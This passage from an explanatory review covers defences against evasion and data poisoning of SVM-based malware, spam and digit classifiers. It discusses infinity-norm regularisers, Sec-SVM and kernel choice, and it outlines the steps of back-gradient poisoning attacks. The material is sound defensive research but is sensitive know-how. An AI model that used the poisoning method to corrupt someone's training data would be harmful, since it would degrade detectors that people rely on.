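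Demontis and colleagues list attacks by adversaries with limited knowledge as future work. They also want to know how a defence against poisoning affects resistance to evasion, and whether another regulariser could trade some security for fewer non-zero coefficients, which would reduce computation.

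## How does the proposal fit the group's other research, and has it held up?

The Cagliari group tried penalising large feature weights, as a defence against evasion, before it applied the same penalty to sample coefficients. The earlier work led to an Android malware detector that is measurably harder to fool. The later version, meant to resist label flips in the training data, has less evidence behind it, and some of the same researchers soon helped design a poisoning attack that goes beyond flipping labels.

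### Even weights and sparse weights

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers*, first presented at a 2016 workshop, Demontis and colleagues measured how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weight over d features:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)

This is the average absolute weight divided by the largest one. It is 1 for the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and 0.25 for (4, 0, 0, 0). They also measured the share of weights that are exactly zero, because a device with little memory or battery power can ignore the features with those weights.

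Because an infinity-norm penalty levels the weights, it leaves few zeros, and even a nearly useless feature gets some weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed the octagonal regulariser, named after the shape of its unit ball in two dimensions:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1

The ℓ1 term penalizes every unit of weight, so a feature that hardly reduces the training errors keeps a weight of zero. A lower ρ gives more zero weights but less protection against sparse attacks.

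They compared five regularisers on detecting malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords and on detecting spam from the presence or absence of 200 words. They trained each classifier on 500 samples. The elastic net in the table mixes the ℓ1 norm with the squared ℓ2 norm.

| Regulariser | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (ordinary SVM) | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
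| Infinity norm | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| ℓ1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

As the attacker altered more features of the malicious samples, the infinity-norm classifier lost accuracy most slowly on both tasks. Its evenness was 100%, meaning that all 114 keywords carried the same weight, either for or against a file. The octagonal classifier also resisted the attack reasonably well, although it ignored more than two thirds of the keywords in the PDF data.

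The evenness figures partly reflect the tuning. Demontis and colleagues chose each classifier's settings using a score that added bonuses for evenness and zero weights to its accuracy. On the PDF data, raising evenness from 50% to 100% counted as much as raising accuracy by 0.05 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Evenness is also an imperfect guide to security. On the PDF data, the octagonal classifier had less even weights than the ordinary SVM but resisted the attack better. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one might break the file. Adding a keyword lowers the score only if its weight is negative, so large positive weights didn't help the attacker, but the evenness measure still counts them.

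The infinity norm helps against large changes to a few pixels but makes the classifier more vulnerable to small changes to many pixels. One example is a handwritten 9 that the attacker tried to pass off as an 8, where a positive score means that the classifier still recognised the 9. When the attacker changed a few pixels a lot, the infinity-norm classifier gave 1.1 and the ordinary SVM −0.19. When the attacker changed many pixels slightly, the infinity-norm classifier gave −0.84 and the ordinary SVM 0.24. This is only one image, but the results match what the theory of dual norms predicts.

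### Curved boundaries

These results are for linear classifiers, whereas the Infinity-norm SVM also works with curved boundaries. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* that the choice of kernel is crucial for curved boundaries. Russu explains in a doctoral thesis that this is because changing a single feature of an input tends to change its similarity to almost every training sample, so a sparse change to the input becomes a dense change in the kernel values.

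This partly answers a question the 2017 paper left open: how a defence against poisoning affects resistance to evasion. If 100 training samples each have a coefficient of 0.01, and an altered input loses 0.5 in similarity to all of them, its score drops by 0.5. The drop would be the same with a single sample whose coefficient is 1. Spreading the coefficients evenly limits the direct effect of any one training sample, but it doesn't necessarily make an altered input less effective.

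Russu recommends the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), against sparse evasion attacks and the RBF kernel, which uses the squared Euclidean distance, against dense ones. The argument rests on an upper limit for the drop in score:

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (1 − exp(−γ‖x − x′‖ₚᵖ))

Here p is 1 for the Laplacian kernel and 2 for the RBF kernel, and αᵢ is negative for legitimate training samples. The limit does not hold in general. For example, if there is one malicious and one legitimate training sample, far apart, with coefficients of 1 and −1, the score of an input that moves from the first to the second falls by almost 2, but the formula allows a drop of at most 1. The derivation treats negative coefficients as positive, so it doesn't account for an attacker who imitates legitimate samples. For the RBF kernel, it also applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where the inequality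 can fail. The advice may still be good, and Russu and colleagues report that their tests on spam and PDF malware support their analysis.

One of their variants gives malicious and legitimate training samples different values of γ. This makes the kernel asymmetric, so standard SVM training may not converge. Russu avoids this problem by using the kernel values as input features for a linear classifier, as the Infinity-norm SVM does.

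### A harder target on Android

The most thorough test of limited feature weights is Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* They worked on Drebin, a detector that inspects an Android app without running it. Each feature records whether the app contains a particular item, such as a permission to send text messages or a certain web address. Drebin uses a linear SVM. Their replacement, Sec-SVM, keeps the SVM's objective and adds a lower and an upper bound on every weight:

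minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

subject to lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j

Tight bounds push many weights to the same size, much as an infinity-norm penalty does. Separate bounds have the advantage of letting a designer allow larger weights for features that are hard to fake. An ordinary SVM already puts a fixed limit, C, on its sample coefficients, so Sec-SVM extends the same kind of protection to features.

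Demontis and colleagues trained each classifier on 30,000 apps with 10,000 features and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of harmless apps would trigger it. Without an attack, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the best of the other detectors, which found over 96%. An attacker who knew everything about the detector could lower the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing only two features per app, but had to change fifteen to lower Sec-SVM's rate to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give a ratio of 7.5.

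Most of the difference comes from the weights. The largest averaged about 2.5 in size in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so an attacker's best single change moved the ordinary SVM's score about five times as far. Sec-SVM also put more weight on signs of malware than on signs of harmlessness, and the attacks against it mostly removed items instead of adding them. Removing items without breaking the app is harder than adding them.

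Demontis and colleagues say that Sec-SVM's performance against well-informed attackers may be unsatisfying. If an attacker changes enough features, the detector can't distinguish the malware from a harmless app, whatever weights it uses.

The group chose the bounds by simulating attacks on held-out apps and favoring settings that withstood the attacks. A defender could choose C for the Infinity-norm SVM the same way, but would need some labels known to be correct.

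The Android results are good evidence for limiting feature weights. They say little about limiting sample coefficients, which false labels can change during training.

### An attack that also moves the features

Demontis's thesis of March 2018 includes the Infinity-norm SVM for samples and repeats the PDF test. Demontis suggests there that the group's results with the infinity norm could be "a useful starting point" for securing other systems, including deep neural networks, but does not develop the idea. The method would need some adapting, because a standard deep network has no per-sample coefficients for the penalty to act on directly. Somebody could train an Infinity-norm SVM on the features from a network's last layers, but those features could already be distorted if the network had learned from the same false labels.

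The thesis also describes a stronger kind of poisoning, from Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. Demontis, Biggio and Roli were among its authors. The attacker copies a training sample, gives the copy a false label and adds it to the training set. The label then stays fixed while the attacker adjusts the features:

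1. Train the classifier on the data, including the false sample.
2. Measure its loss on a separate set of clean samples.
3. Work out which small change in the false sample's features would raise that loss fastest.
4. Make the change and start again, until the loss stops rising.

The third step is difficult because moving the sample changes the whole trained classifier. Earlier attacks calculated the effect from equations that hold only once training has converged, and the computation required could grow with the cube of the number of parameters. Back-gradient optimisation instead trains for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through them, adding up how the sample affected each one. It recomputes the earlier parameters as it goes, so it doesn't have to store them all. This makes the attack feasible against neural networks.

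Muñoz-González and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 emails at a time from Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. In a test on handwritten digits, false samples making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled a linear classifier's error and did far more damage than random label flips. The comparison did not include carefully chosen flips, such as those of ALFA-tilt, so it does not show how much of the extra damage came from moving the features.

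A convolutional network, a deep network commonly used for images, proved harder to poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten false samples to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the network's error rose only slightly. Ten samples designed for a linear classifier raised that classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Demontis suggests in the thesis that a large network may be able to memorise the false samples without changing what it has learned about the rest. But the attacker controlled only about 1% of the data, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

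### Why a limit on coefficients is not enough

Flipping a label does not change any kernel values, but the back-gradient attacker chooses the false sample's features and therefore its similarity to every other sample. Sample i contributes αᵢk(x, xᵢ) to the score of an input x, and the Infinity-norm SVM limits only αᵢ.

With a linear kernel the second factor can be large. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe each Spambase email by 54 binary features, each marking whether a certain word occurs, so a linear kernel counts the listed words that two emails share. An attacker could write an email containing all 54 words, which would share every listed word that any other email contains. Even if no coefficient exceeds t, this email could change another email's score by up to 54t. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the emails already in the training set.

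An RBF kernel never exceeds 1, so limiting the sample's coefficient also limits its direct contribution. The attacker can still place the sample where it does the most harm during training, such as in a sparse region near the boundary, where few correctly labelled samples offset it.

The back-gradient attack also starts from a flipped label, and it changes the features only while doing so increases the damage. A classifier that withstands the finished attack must therefore also withstand the flipped labels alone, but the reverse need not hold.

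In the outline of her thesis, Demontis presents the Infinity-norm SVM as a countermeasure "against this attack", meaning the new back-gradient poisoning attack, but her experiments don't test the two together. She tests the Infinity-norm SVM against random label flips and ALFA-tilt, and the back-gradient attack against classifiers other than SVMs. This is a pity, because she also argues that a defence should face strong attacks before anyone trusts it, and notes that researchers broke many published defences almost as soon as they appeared.

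The back-gradient attack is difficult to test on the infinity-norm SVM because it needs a classifier that learns in small, smooth steps, and solving a linear programme does not train the SVM that way. An attacker could instead plan the false samples against a smooth substitute and hope that they also work on the real classifier. So even if the attack cannot run directly, that is not evidence of robustness.

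### What makes a poisoned sample work elsewhere

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) examines whether samples designed to attack one classifier, the substitute, also harm another, the target. It covers both evasion and poisoning, with experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In both kinds of attack, success depended on how sensitive the target was to changes in the attacker's sample, and on how closely the substitute's gradients, the directions in which a small change has the greatest effect, aligned with the target's. Simpler substitutes usually worked better, because their loss varies less erratically and the attacker is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

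Demontis and colleagues conclude that reducing a classifier's sensitivity, for example through regularisation, may protect it against both evasion and poisoning. This fits the 2017 finding that the most resistant classifiers did best at low C. The conclusion does not particularly support the infinity norm, since other regularisers can also reduce sensitivity. It also does not deal directly with label flips, because the theory concerns attackers who adjust features in small steps, and a label can only switch from one class to the other.

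The 2017 experiments may have tested the Infinity-norm SVM with label flips planned against an ordinary SVM, and the dependence on gradients strengthens that doubt.

### Reception

The University of Genoa's record of the 2017 paper by Demontis and colleagues lists eight citations in Scopus, a database of research papers, as of October 2025. That is few for a paper almost nine years old, but citation counts do not show whether the method works or whether anyone has repeated the experiments.

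Part of the software for a new test is already public. Biggio and Melis implemented Sec-SVM as the class *CClassifierSecSVM* in SecML, a Python library for studying the security of machine learning. The class trains a linear classifier with optional bounds on its weights. If a researcher gives it kernel values as input features, the weights become sample coefficients, and the bounded classifier closely resembles the Infinity-norm SVM, though it also keeps the ℓ2 penalty. Switching off the bounds leaves only that penalty, without changing the loss or the decision function.

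The code needs a small repair first because the stopping tolerance and the step-size setting share one stored value. The default tolerance of 0.0001 overwrites the default step setting of 0.5, which makes the search for a smaller step useless.

The 2017 paper lacks a comparison between the infinity norm and the ℓ2 norm. Running both versions on the same data, with label flips chosen separately to attack each, would come close to that comparison.
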